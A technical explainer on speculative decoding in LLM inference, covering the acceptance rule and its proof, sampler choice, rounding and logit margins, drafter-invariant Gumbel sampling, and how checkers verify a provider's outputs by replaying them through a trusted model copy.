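# Speculative decoding and the checking of LLM inference by recomputation

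## How speculative decoding works and what "the same output" can mean

Speculative decoding makes a large language model (LLM) produce text faster. A fast program, the drafter, guesses the next few words. The large model, called the target model because its output is what the user asked for, then scores all the guesses in one pass, and the software keeps as many of them as it can. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced the method at Google Research in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), working independently at DeepMind, published nearly the same method in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. Both teams made their models roughly twice as fast or faster, and both proved that in exact arithmetic the method does not change the probability of any possible text.

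That proof is about probabilities, but someone checking a company's work usually has one text to check. The company that runs the model (the provider) returns a text, and an outside party (the checker) runs the same prompt through its own copy of the model and compares the results. If the provider used speculative decoding and the checker did not, the two texts can differ even though both ran the right model correctly. To tell this harmless difference from a real fault, the checker needs to know something about how a model picks its words.

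### Tokens, logits and samplers

An LLM reads and writes tokens: whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. A formula called the softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

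$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider chooses. Two tokens with logits 2 and 1 get probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27 at $T=1$, and about 0.88 and 0.12 at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1. At $T=0$ the software picks that token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between logits matter. The gap between the two highest logits is called the logit margin, and much of what follows depends on it.

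At any other temperature, the software draws each token at random. It uses a pseudo-random sequence of numbers determined entirely by a starting number, called the seed. There are two common ways to turn those numbers into a token.

Inverse transform sampling lays the tokens end to end along a segment of length 1, each taking up as much room as its probability, and throws a dart. If $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $F_j$ is the sum of the first $j$ probabilities, the sampler returns

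$$X = v_J, \qquad J = \min\{\,j : U \le F_j\,\}$$

With probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for tokens A, B and C, the boundaries are 0.5 and 0.8, so $U = 0.62$ selects B.

Gumbel-Max sampling needs one random number $U_v$ for every token in the vocabulary. It adds noise to each logit and takes the largest result:

$$X = \arg\max_v \left(\frac{z_v}{T} + G_v\right), \qquad G_v = -\log(-\log U_v)$$

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, proves by a short integral that this returns each token with exactly its softmax probability. The reason is easier to see in an equivalent method from Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2025), *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, which picks the token with the smallest value of $-\ln(U_v)/p(v)$. Each value is distributed like the waiting time for a random event with rate $p(v)$. The chance that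 a given event happens first is its share of the total rate, which is $p(v)$ because the probabilities sum to 1. If the random numbers for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, the waiting times are 3.2, 1.2 and 3.5, so the method picks B.

Gumbel-Max uses one random number for every token in the vocabulary each time it picks a token, but it needs no sorting or running sums, which suits graphics processors (GPUs). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern inference engines use it. The two samplers give each token the same probability but can pick different tokens from the same seed, so a checker who knows the seed but guesses the wrong sampler will get a different text.

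### The key-value cache, prefill and decode

A transformer, the design behind nearly all LLMs, uses all the earlier tokens to score the next one. To avoid reprocessing them each time, every layer stores two vectors per past token, a key and a value, in the key-value cache. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) puts the size of this cache at roughly 40 GiB for a single request of 128,000 tokens on a model like the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

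A request has two phases. In prefill, the model processes many prompt tokens in parallel in one pass and fills the cache. In decode, it generates one token per pass and adds one entry to each layer's cache. Pass width, the number of token positions a pass computes at once, is large in prefill and 1 in plain decoding.

Decode is the slow phase, mostly because the hardware has to read all the model's weights and the whole cache from memory for each new token. The processors spend much of the time waiting for this data. Chen and colleagues point out that memory bandwidth divided by model size sets a ceiling on plain decoding speed. Speculative decoding can save time because scoring a handful of tokens in one pass moves almost the same data as scoring one, and so takes almost the same time.

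A checker can also process tokens in parallel, because it already has the finished text. In replay, it feeds the prompt and the claimed output through its trusted copy of the model as one long prompt and gets the logits at every position at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of decode, so checking a text takes much less compute time than generating it.

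### One round of speculative decoding

Here $p$ is the target model's probabilities and $q$ is the drafter's, both after applying temperature and any cut-offs for unlikely tokens. Chen and colleagues swap the two letters. A round with $\gamma$ guesses goes as follows.

1. The drafter samples $\gamma$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_\gamma$, one after another, from its own distributions $q_1, \dots, q_\gamma$.
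2. The target model takes the text so far plus all $\gamma$ guesses and computes, in one scoring pass, its distributions $p_1, \dots, p_{\gamma+1}$: one for each guessed position and one for the position after the last guess.
3. Going from left to right, the software accepts guess $x_i$ with probability $\min(1,\, p_i(x_i)/q_i(x_i))$.
4. At the first rejection it throws away that guess and all later ones, and draws a replacement from what is left of $p$ once $q$ has been subtracted:

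$$p'(x) = \frac{\max(p(x)-q(x),\,0)}{\sum_{u}\max(p(u)-q(u),\,0)}$$

5. If all the guesses survive, it draws one bonus token from $p_{\gamma+1}$, which the scoring pass has already produced.

Every round therefore yields at least one token and at most $\gamma+1$, and the target model never makes more passes than it would alone. In an example from Leviathan and colleagues, a 38-token sentence took nine passes of the target model.

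Greedy decoding is a special case in which the target's distribution puts all its weight on the top token. The rule then accepts a guess if and only if it is the target's highest-scoring token, and otherwise writes that token in its place. It uses no random numbers. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) states this version of the rule on its own.

The proof that the sampled version preserves the distribution takes a few lines. A token $x$ can come out in two ways. Either the drafter proposes it and the software accepts it, which happens with probability

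$$q(x)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) = \min(p(x), q(x)),$$

or the software rejects some proposal and $x$ turns up as the replacement. The overall chance of a rejection is $1 - \sum_u \min(p(u), q(u))$. Since the $p(u)$ sum to 1, this equals $\sum_u \max(p(u)-q(u), 0)$, which is exactly the denominator of $p'$. The two cancel, and the replacement route contributes $\max(p(x)-q(x), 0)$. Adding the routes gives

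$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + \max(p(x)-q(x),\,0) = p(x).$$

This holds at each position given the tokens before it, so it holds for the whole text.

For example, suppose there are three tokens, the target gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the drafter gives them (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

| Token | Target $p$ | Drafter $q$ | Proposed and accepted | Added by replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
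| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The drafter proposes A too often, so the software keeps it only five times in six, which lowers its probability from 0.6 to 0.5. The software always keeps B and C. In the one round in ten where it rejects A, it always substitutes C, the only token the drafter proposes too rarely, which adds the missing 0.1 to C's probability.

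The subtraction in step 4 is easy to omit, because drawing the replacement from $p$ itself seems natural. Without it, the totals would be 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, so C would appear little more than half as often as it should, though the text would still read well.

Nothing in the proof asks the drafter to be any good. A bad drafter costs time and leaves the probabilities alone, which is why the drafter can be a small model, an extra head on the target model, or a lookup that copies from earlier text. What a good drafter buys is a higher acceptance rate. That rate is $\sum_u \min(p(u), q(u))$, or 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences), and here it is 0.9. If every position had acceptance rate $\alpha$, independently of the others, a round would yield on average

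$$1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^\gamma = \frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens, which for $\alpha = 0.9$ and four guesses is about 4.1. To get the speedup, Leviathan and colleagues divide by $\gamma c + 1$, where $c$ is the time for one drafter step as a fraction of one target pass. With $c = 0.05$ the 4.1 becomes 3.4.

### Speed, and how common speculation is

The first measurements came close to such figures. Leviathan and colleagues paired T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, with a 77-million-parameter drafter. The pair translated English into German 2.6 times faster than T5-XXL alone when sampling and 3.4 times faster when decoding greedily. Chen and colleagues paired the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with a 4-billion-parameter drafter and generated summaries 1.9 times faster and code, where the next token is often easy to predict, almost 2.5 times faster.

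Both teams handled one request at a time, but a commercial server handles many. *Speculative Decoding*, a 2026 MLSys paper by Liu, Yu and colleagues, measured the method with many requests running together in vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine. On school maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one drafter (EAGLE, which adds a few layers to the target model) gave a speedup of 1.73× for a single request and 1.21× for a batch of 128. A full batch keeps the processors busy, so the work spent on rejected guesses takes processor time away from other requests.

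The drafter's speed matters as much as its acceptance rate. Liu and colleagues found acceptance rates of about 76% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 81% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, each with a small model as drafter and three guesses per round. But one drafter step took about an eighth as long as a target pass for Llama, and an estimated three eighths as long for Qwen3. With these figures, the formula above gives a speedup of about 2.0 for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen3, despite Qwen3's higher acceptance rate. They also measured a substantially lower gain on Qwen3.

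So the gains on a busy server are smaller than the early papers might suggest, and still worth having. Liu and colleagues describe speculative decoding as widely used in chat, question answering and coding. In vLLM's *Speculative Decoding*, the engine's documentation page on the subject, the developers list seven methods:

- EAGLE
- multi-token prediction, with drafting heads that developers train together with the target model
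- a separate draft model
- a parallel draft model
- a multi-layer perceptron (a small neural network)
- n-gram lookup, which copies phrases from earlier in the text
- suffix decoding, another method that needs no draft model

An operator can turn on the last two without training anything or finding a second model. A checker in 2026 has to consider that any provider may be using speculative decoding with a drafter the checker knows nothing about.

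### Rounding and the logit margin

Everything so far assumed exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers to a limited number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, because rounding the first sum drops the 0.1, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1.

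Computing a logit takes many sums, and the GPU routines that do this (kernels) divide each sum among processor cores in whatever way is fastest for the matrix's shape. A different shape may mean a different order of addition, which changes the last digits of the result. Thinking Machines, an AI company, gives a short program that multiplies one row of a matrix on its own and then as part of a 2,048-row matrix. The two results differ, though each is repeatable. On a busy server, the number of requests in a batch keeps changing, so the last digits of the logits change too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the same greedy request, run 1,000 times on a large Qwen model, returned 80 different texts.

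Speculation changes the shape along another dimension. A plain decoding pass is one position wide and a scoring pass with $\gamma$ guesses is $\gamma+1$ wide, so the two run different kernels even when the server handles a single request (Khan and R, 2026, *Vega-Fafnir*). The wide pass also writes its slightly different keys and values into the cache, where later passes read them.

Rounding differences usually don't change the text. Suppose token $a$'s logit exceeds token $b$'s by a margin $m$, and rounding shifts the two logits by $e_a$ and $e_b$. Greedy decoding switches to $b$ only if $e_b - e_a > m$, which practically never happens when $m$ is 3 but easily can when $m$ is 0.01. Small margins are more common than one might think because the number formats are coarse. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format popular for LLMs, a number between 16 and 32 can only be a multiple of 0.125, so two close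 logits of that size often round to the same value. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, has steps of about 0.016 in that range.

The experiments in *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) fit this picture closely. They compared greedy text generated with and without speculation in float16 and found 47 distinct places where the two first diverged. The margin was at most 0.023 at these places and exactly zero at 25 of them, compared with a median of 3.0 over all 30,000 generated positions.

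Rounding can also change which token is sampled. Under Gumbel-Max, this can happen when the two highest scores are close after the noise is added. Under inverse transform, it can happen when $U$ falls close to the boundary between two tokens. If $U$ is 0.4999 and rounding moves the boundary between A and B from 0.5 to 0.4998, the sampler returns B instead of A.

One changed token can change all the text after it, because the model conditions on its own output. Chen and colleagues warned in their original paper that the outputs of two runs could diverge wildly after such a change. How often this happens depends on the model, the number format and the length of the text. Khan and R saw divergence in most of their prompts with a small Qwen model in bfloat16.

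### Same distribution, same tokens, same bits

People who say that speculation gives "the same output" can mean quite different things by it.

"The same output" can mean the same distribution, so that over many runs each text comes up as often as it would from the target model alone. The proof above establishes this, up to rounding, and researchers usually mean this when they call the method lossless. Because it is a claim about frequencies, no single text can confirm or refute it. Chen and colleagues tested it by comparing benchmark scores with and without speculation, and got 0.112 against 0.114 on a summarisation measure and 45.1% against 47.0% on code. These results are reassuring but weak evidence, since many different distributions would get similar scores.

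"The same output" may mean the same tokens for a given prompt and seed. Greedy decoding would meet this standard if not for rounding. Sampling with the standard speculative algorithm would not, even in exact arithmetic. Plain inverse transform sampling uses one random number per token, whereas speculation uses one to draft the token, another for the acceptance test, and sometimes a third to choose a replacement, so the same seed's random numbers go to different decisions. Chen and colleagues say that identical outputs should not be expected, both for this reason and because of rounding. Daliri and colleagues use the Gumbel trick to build drafter-invariant sampling, which removes the output's dependence on the drafter.

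"The same output" can also mean bitwise identical logits. This requires the same hardware, the same software and the same order of addition, or else batch-invariant kernels, which return the same bits for a sequence regardless of what else the GPU computes alongside it.

These senses of "the same output" do not quite form a ranking from weak to strong. Two runs with bit-identical logits will still produce different texts if they use the random seed differently, and runs whose logits never match exactly can produce the same text, token for token, because the differences are usually too small to change which token is chosen. vLLM's developers separate these claims in their documentation. They test that the sampler converges on the target distribution and that greedy decoding produces the same text with and without speculation, but they do not guarantee that a token's log probability will be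 stable between runs.

### Why anyone recomputes a provider's text

A customer who pays for a particular model sees only text, and the provider has an incentive to run something cheaper, such as a smaller model or the right one with its weights rounded to 4 bits each (quantisation). Honest providers also have bugs. Karvonen and colleagues point to vendors whose versions of the open model Kimi K2 behaved very differently from a reference copy, and to a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. Providers therefore also benefit from a check that catches such faults before customers do.

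Running the prompt again and comparing the texts fails for the reasons above, even when everyone is honest. Replay works better because it scores the provider's own tokens one by one, so a single switched token does not affect the scoring of everything after it. Rounding differences remain, though. A replay processes many positions in one pass, while each of the provider's passes covered only a few, whether one or five, so the checker's logits will differ slightly from the provider's either way.

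The margin between the top two logits helps the checker interpret a mismatch. When a text generated greedily in float16 contains the checker's second choice, rounding is enough to explain it if the top two logits are 0.02 apart at that point. If they are 3 apart, the checker should look for a different model, a wrong setting, a bug, or a provider who accepts drafted tokens more freely than the algorithm allows.

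## One seed, two draft models: why the sampled text changes

Rounding can make an honest provider's text differ from a checker's. Standard speculative sampling can too, even with exact arithmetic. If a provider switches draft models but keeps the prompt, target model and seed the same, the sampled text can change.

Daliri and colleagues demonstrate this with three of Google's Gemma models. They asked the largest, with 27 billion parameters, whether efficient approximations exist for NP-hard problems. On its own it answered "Yes some NP-hard problems have efficient approximation algorithms." With a 9-billion-parameter drafter the answer became "Yes often within a bounded factor of the optimal solution." With a 2-billion-parameter drafter it became "Yes NP-hard problems often have efficient approximation algorithms." All three are proper samples from the large model. But a checker who ran the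 large model with the right seed and no drafter would reproduce only the first answer.

### How the drafter affects the choice

Sampling one token with two different draft models shows why the text changes. The target model from the earlier example gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In this example, the seed produces 0.55 for the draft draw and 0.5 for the acceptance test with both draft models.

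| | Probabilities | Token at 0.55 | Chance of acceptance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | A | 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 | A |
| Drafter 2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | B | 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 | B |
| No drafter | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | B | no test | B |

The acceptance draw of 0.5 is below both acceptance probabilities, 0.83 and 0.6, so the software accepts either drafter's guess. The output token is A with Drafter 1 and B with Drafter 2. Plain inverse transform sampling from the target also gives B.

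The proof in the previous section guarantees that both drafters preserve the target's probabilities, but the same random numbers can produce different tokens with each drafter. Across all combinations of the two random numbers, these drafters lead to different tokens 46% of the time. Real models usually give the most likely next token a higher probability than in this example, so disagreements are rarer, but a text of several hundred tokens has several hundred chances for one.

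The standard rule uses the drafter's probabilities $q$ twice, first in the acceptance test and then to build the replacement distribution. This gives the rule the highest possible acceptance rate, but it also makes the sampled text depend on the drafter.

### The length of the draft matters too

Even with a single draft model, the sampled text depends on how many tokens the model drafts per round. Suppose the software takes its random numbers from one stream, $r_1, r_2, r_3, \ldots$, and accepts every drafted token. With one drafted token per round, it uses $r_1$ for the draft, $r_2$ for the acceptance test and $r_3$ for the bonus token, which is the second token of the text. With two, it uses $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the drafts, $r_3$ and $r_4$ for the tests, and $r_5$ for the bonus token. The second token of the text now depends on $r_2$ and $r_4$ instead of $r_3$, and all later tokens also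 use different random numbers. A rejection changes the numbering again, because the software skips the remaining tests and may need a number to choose the replacement.

A programmer can stop the shifting by tying each random number to a position in the text. In *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think*, Zeng and Zanette (2026) compute every number from the request's seed and the token's position, with separate sequences for drafting, acceptance tests and sampling from the target model. A round that ends early then doesn't change the random numbers for later positions.

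Giving every position its own random numbers still doesn't make the standard rule reproducible. At a drafted position, a draft draw and an acceptance draw together decide the token, but at a bonus position the software samples directly from the target. In the toy example, a position inside Drafter 1's draft comes out as A, while a position just after the draft, sampled from the target with a draw of 0.55, comes out as B. Changing the draft length can change which positions are bonus positions, and so change the text. Some engines shorten drafts when many requests compete for the processors, so under the standard rule their text could depend on how busy the server was.

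### Using the same random numbers for both models

Daliri and colleagues remove the drafter from the decision. They use the Gumbel trick in its waiting-time form. The seed fixes one set of random numbers $u_v$ for each position in the text, and both models use that set. A round goes like this:

1. The drafter picks the token with the smallest $-\ln(u_v)/q(v)$, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the next position's numbers until it has $\gamma$ guesses.
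2. The target model scores all the guesses in one pass.
3. Going from left to right, the software uses the same numbers to find the target's own pick, the token with the smallest $-\ln(u_v)/p(v)$, and puts it in the text.
4. If the pick equals the guess, the software moves on to the next position. At the first mismatch it throws away the remaining guesses, since they continue a text that no longer exists.
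5. If every guess matches, the target picks one more token from the final set of probabilities.

There is no acceptance test and no replacement distribution. In the toy example, the random numbers 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 for A, B and C give the following waiting times.

| | A | B | C | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.39 | 1.70 | 6.02 | A |
| Drafter 1 | 1.16 | 1.70 | 12.04 | A |
| Drafter 2 | 2.31 | 1.02 | 6.02 | B |

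Drafter 1 correctly guesses A, which saves time. Drafter 2 guesses B, and the target rejects it. The text gets A in both cases, as it would with these numbers and no drafter. The next position then starts from the same text and the same numbers, so the same argument applies there and at every later position. In exact arithmetic, the whole text therefore depends only on the prompt, the target model and the seed, which is what "drafter-invariant" means.

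The Gemma demonstration gave the same answer with either drafter and with none: "Yes some NP-hard problems have efficient approximation algorithms." The answer has nine tokens, including the end marker. The 9-billion-parameter drafter guessed six of them correctly and the 2-billion-parameter drafter guessed four. One short answer illustrates the theorem but is little evidence of how the method behaves over long texts, where rounding can still change the choice between nearly tied tokens.

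### How often the two models agree

Speculation only saves time when the drafter and the target pick the same token. A random number close to 1 gives a token a short waiting time in both models, so they often agree. But the standard rule produces agreement at least as often because it uses both distributions. Its acceptance rate is $1-D$, where $D$ is the total variation distance between them, and this is the highest possible chance of agreement.

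For the Gumbel method, Daliri and colleagues derive the exact chance of agreement and a lower bound:

$$\Pr[\text{agree}] = \sum_j \frac{1}{\sum_i \max(p_i/p_j,\; q_i/q_j)} \;\ge\; \frac{1-D}{1+D}$$

The outer sum runs over the tokens with nonzero probability under both models. The formula follows from the waiting times. Token $j$ wins in both models if $-\ln u_j$ is smaller than $-\ln u_i$ divided by $\max(p_i/p_j, q_i/q_j)$, for every other token $i$. The first quantity is a waiting time with rate 1, and each of the others is a waiting time with rate $\max(p_i/p_j, q_i/q_j)$, so the chance that $j$ comes first is 1 divided by the sum of all the rates.

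In the toy example, $D$ is 0.1 for Drafter 1 and 0.2 for Drafter 2. Drafter 1 agrees with the target 87% of the time, where the lower bound is 82% and the best possible rate is 90%. Drafter 2 agrees 77% of the time, where the lower bound is 67% and the best possible rate is 80%.

Without communication, no single method that both models run can guarantee more than this lower bound for every pair of distributions. Daliri and colleagues prove this for $D = 1/2$ using three distributions over three tokens: $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$, $(1/2, 0, 1/2)$ and $(0, 1/2, 1/2)$. Any two of them are at distance 1/2. Suppose a method turns a distribution and some shared random numbers into a token, and is run on all three distributions with the same random numbers. The three results can't all be the same token, because each token is impossible under one of the distributions, so at most one pair of results can match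 at a time. The chances of a match for the three pairs therefore add up to at most 1, and some pair matches at most a third of the time. The lower bound for $D = 1/2$ is also 1/3, whereas a rule that sees both distributions would reach 1/2.

An existing method, Weighted MinHash, meets the bound. It gives each token an interval of length 1 and shades a part whose length equals the token's probability. It then picks random points along the whole row of intervals until one lands in a shaded part. Both models use the same points, each with its own shading. Daliri and colleagues prove that, for every pair of distributions, Gumbel sampling makes the two models agree at least as often as Weighted MinHash does. Their example compares $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$ with $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$, where $D = 1/3$. The lower bound is 1/2, Weighted MinHash reaches 7/12, and Gumbel sampling reaches 2/3, the highest rate possible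 for any method. In the toy example above, the two methods tie because each drafter has only two of the three probabilities wrong.

They also tested both methods on real next-token probabilities. They took 32 positions from each of several Gemma answers and, at each position, sampled 20,000 times from the 27-billion and the 2-billion-parameter models, using the same random numbers for both. The two models picked the same token more often with Gumbel sampling than with Weighted MinHash throughout, and the agreement rate with Gumbel sampling was often close to $1-D$.

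### What drafter-invariance costs

Decoding could be much slower if the acceptance rate is at the lower bound. By the earlier formula, a long draft with acceptance rate $\alpha$ yields about $1/(1-\alpha)$ tokens per round. This is $1/D$ for the standard rule and $(1+D)/(2D)$ at the lower bound, so a good drafter could lose almost half its tokens per round.

The measured loss is far smaller. Rowan, Phan and Khisti (2025), in *Gumbel-max List Sampling for Distribution Coupling with Multiple Samples*, compared the two rules with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as the target, a half-billion-parameter one as the drafter, and four guesses per round at temperature 1. The Gumbel method yielded 4.16 tokens per pass of the target model on school maths problems, against 4.18 for the standard rule. It yielded 3.69 against 3.75 on code and 3.32 against 3.43 on general reasoning questions, so the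 largest loss was about 3%. In wall-clock time, it ran between 0.6% faster and 2.2% slower than the standard rule. The comparison covers only one pair of models from one family, and the loss might be larger with a drafter that matched its target less well.

### Several drafts at once

Some systems have the drafter write several alternative continuations, which the target scores together. Rowan and colleagues extend the Gumbel method to this case. Each of the $K$ drafts gets its own set of random numbers, which the drafter uses as before. For each token, the target takes the shortest of the $K$ waiting times $-\ln u$ and divides it by $p$, then picks the token with the smallest result. Taking the shortest of $K$ independent waiting times multiplies every token's rate by the same factor, so the target still samples from exactly its own distribution.

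Suppose the toy example has a second draft with the numbers 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. The shortest waiting times across the two drafts are then 0.69 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.69 for C, and after division by $p$ the target picks B, whereas it picked A with the original draft alone. Drafter 1 also picks B with the second set of numbers, so the second draft is accepted and the round continues. The text therefore depends on the number of drafts, and a checker would need to know that number to regenerate the text from the seed.

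The sampled text can depend on the drafted tokens as well. After each position, the algorithm drops the drafts that failed to match and uses only the remaining drafts' random numbers for the next pick. Rowan and colleagues call this conditional drafter invariance, meaning that the same drafted tokens lead to the same text, whichever model wrote them. Under what they call strong drafter invariance, the drafts have no influence on the text. This requires the target model to keep using all $K$ sets of random numbers, including those of rejected drafts, which lowers the chance of a match. The table gives their results with eight drafts, in tokens per target pass. SpecInfer is an earlier method that uses acceptance tests to decide between several drafts.

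| Method | School maths | Code | General reasoning | Text also depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecInfer | 4.75 | 4.54 | 4.19 | drafted tokens and their probabilities |
| Conditional invariance | 4.78 | 4.55 | 4.18 | drafted tokens |
| Strong invariance | 4.76 | 4.46 | 4.09 | number of drafts |

Here strong invariance reduces performance by about 2% at most, but the loss is larger when the drafts come from mismatched distributions. With two drafters at temperatures 0.5 and 1.0 and a target at 2.0, the conditional version produced 4.75 tokens per pass on school maths and the strong version produced 4.22. The conditional version was 11.5% faster than ordinary single-draft speculation, while the strong version was 1.2% slower.

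Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes*, propose an intermediate definition. It allows the drafter to influence how many tokens a round produces but, given that number, not which tokens they are. They prove that their method accepts drafts more often than the conditional version. They are interested in watermarking, in which a provider uses a secret key to choose the random numbers and someone with the key later tests whether the text fits them. Like a checker, that person usually has the finished text but not the drafts.

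### Keeping only what the target would have drawn

The drafter must sample its guesses under the standard rule, but not when the software always keeps the target's own pick. Suppose Drafter 1 always proposed A, its most likely token, and the software ran the standard test as if A had been drawn at random. The software would accept A five times in six and substitute C otherwise, so B would never appear. Dumoulin, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pando* that having to sample is awkward for systems that arrange their guesses in a tree, because these systems are meant to pick the most likely branches deliberately. Recent systems that reshape the tree every round therefore use a method called target sampling, in which the target samples its own token at each branching point and the round continues only if the tree contains that token.

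*ReAnchor* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule with drafters that produce a whole block of tokens in one pass. It accepts drafted tokens for as long as they match tokens sampled independently from the target, so it never needs the drafter's probabilities. However, matches are less likely than with shared random numbers. In the toy example, Drafter 1 and the target would agree 41% of the time if they drew independently and 50% if the drafter always proposed A, compared with 87% if they shared random numbers. Drafting a tree with several branches makes up some of the difference.

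Sharing the random numbers can also make generation faster, because the software can generate them before drafting begins. Zeng and Zanette use them to predict which tokens the target will pick and build the tree accordingly. Across 16 pairs of target and drafter, their method produced text 4% to 25% faster than the drafters' original tree methods. Drafters given the target's random numbers produced 11% to 24% more tokens per pass than drafters given none. In a control experiment, giving the drafter unrelated random numbers reduced tokens per pass by 11% to 14% from the same baseline. Dumoulin and colleagues used a similar idea with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and gained up to 8.4% in tokens per pass. Providers therefore have their own reason, speed, to use a sampling method whose output doesn't depend on the drafter.

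If the drafter can see the random numbers, the software has to generate each position's numbers once and keep them. Suppose the numbers for a distant position favour a token to which the drafter gives a low probability. The drafter uses its guesses elsewhere, and the round ends before reaching that position. If the software then generated fresh numbers, the original ones would be lost, whereas numbers favouring a token the drafter rated likely would already have been used. As Dumoulin and colleagues point out, the output would drift towards the drafter's estimates. Zeng and Zanette derive the numbers from the seed and the position, so all branches of the same length share a set. Dumoulin and colleagues derive them from the text so far, so each branch has its own. A checker who regenerates the numbers needs to know which method was used.

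The approach also works for diffusion language models, which fill in blanks in varying order instead of writing from left to right. *On the SPOT* (2026) proves that, for a fixed table of Gumbel noise, such a model commits the same tokens in the same order whichever draft model is used. The software accepts a drafted step only if it matches the step the target model would take with the same noise.

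### Which engines do this

Outsiders can't easily tell which rule a provider's engine follows. An engine that uses Gumbel-Max for ordinary sampling, as most do, can still run the standard acceptance test on its drafts. One piece of software can also use both rules. Zeng and Zanette's method follows the target's own picks when it drafts trees, but it keeps the standard rule in a second mode, which prepares the next round's drafts while the target is still scoring the current ones.

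Zeng and Zanette built their tree method into vLLM and SGLang, another widely used open-source engine, which shows that both can sample this way at full speed. Their implementation doesn't show which rule the released versions use. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* documentation page, the seed defaults to 0 and users cannot leave it unset, because the processes that share a job need to sample the same outputs in speculative decoding. A shared seed makes the processes in one run sample the same outputs under either rule, so the default is no evidence that a second run with a different draft model would return the same text.

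Anyone with a copy of the engine can test whether the draft model changes the sampled text by running one prompt with one seed, first without speculation and then with two different draft models. If the engine keeps only tokens the target model itself picks and ties each random number to a token position, the three texts match except where rounding changes a close pick. Under the standard rule, they usually diverge early, as the Gemma answers did at the second token.

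## Greedy decoding of Qwen3-0.6B with and without speculation

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so any difference between text generated with and without speculation comes from rounding. In November 2026, Khan and R of Intel measured how often such differences occur with a small model and traced where in the computation they arise.

### The experiment

Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, ran in bfloat16 on one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card. The prompts were school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and multiple-choice science questions from the ARC benchmark, and the model wrote at most 128 tokens for each prompt. The drafter was a lookup that found the most recent earlier occurrence of the text's last few tokens (three at most) and proposed the four tokens that followed it.

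Khan and R compared every other run with a reference run, which processed each prompt alone, using one pass for the prompt and then one pass per token. They repeated the reference run on 60 prompts and got the same 60 texts. This fits Thinking Machines' point that the GPU kernels in a model's forward pass are deterministic, so the same computation arranged the same way returns the same bits. Any change in the text therefore came from arranging the computation differently.

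They tried three other arrangements on 150 prompts. The first used speculation, with four drafted tokens per pass. The second put filler tokens in front of each prompt until its length was a multiple of 64. The third ran these padded prompts in batches of four.

| Arrangement | Outputs that changed | Median position of the first change |
|---|---|---|
| Four drafted tokens per pass | 90 of 150 (60%) | 62 |
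| Padded prompt | 102 of 150 (68%) | 34 |
| Batch of four | 104 of 150 (69%) | 44 |

Speculation changed slightly fewer texts than padding and batching did. Inference engines routinely pad and batch, so a provider that doesn't use speculative decoding could still return a changed text two times out of three.

The percentage of outputs that speculation changes depends on their length. Speculation had changed 32% of the outputs by token 64 and 60% by token 128, and the share of unchanged outputs fell steadily, without a sharp drop at any position. If the rate over the first 128 tokens held for 512 tokens, about one output in forty would be unchanged. The real share would probably be higher, because rounding is less likely to change the output for some prompts than for others.

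Speculation changed 41% of the maths answers, but 81% of the answers to the easier ARC questions and 74% of the answers to the harder ones. Positions with a logit margin of 0.25 or less were also rarer in the maths answers, at 5.6%, against 10.2% for the easier ARC questions and 10.8% for the harder ones. Small margins don't explain why answers to the easier ARC questions changed more often than answers to the harder ones, but with 43 and 34 prompts that difference could be chance.

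### Every change began at a close call

Across the three arrangements, 296 outputs changed. Each first diverged at a position where the reference's margin was 0.375 or less, and only one of these margins was above 0.25. The median margin over all positions was 3.12, and 10.9% of positions had a margin of 0.375 or less. Exact ties made up 39% of the first divergences and 1.5% of all positions.

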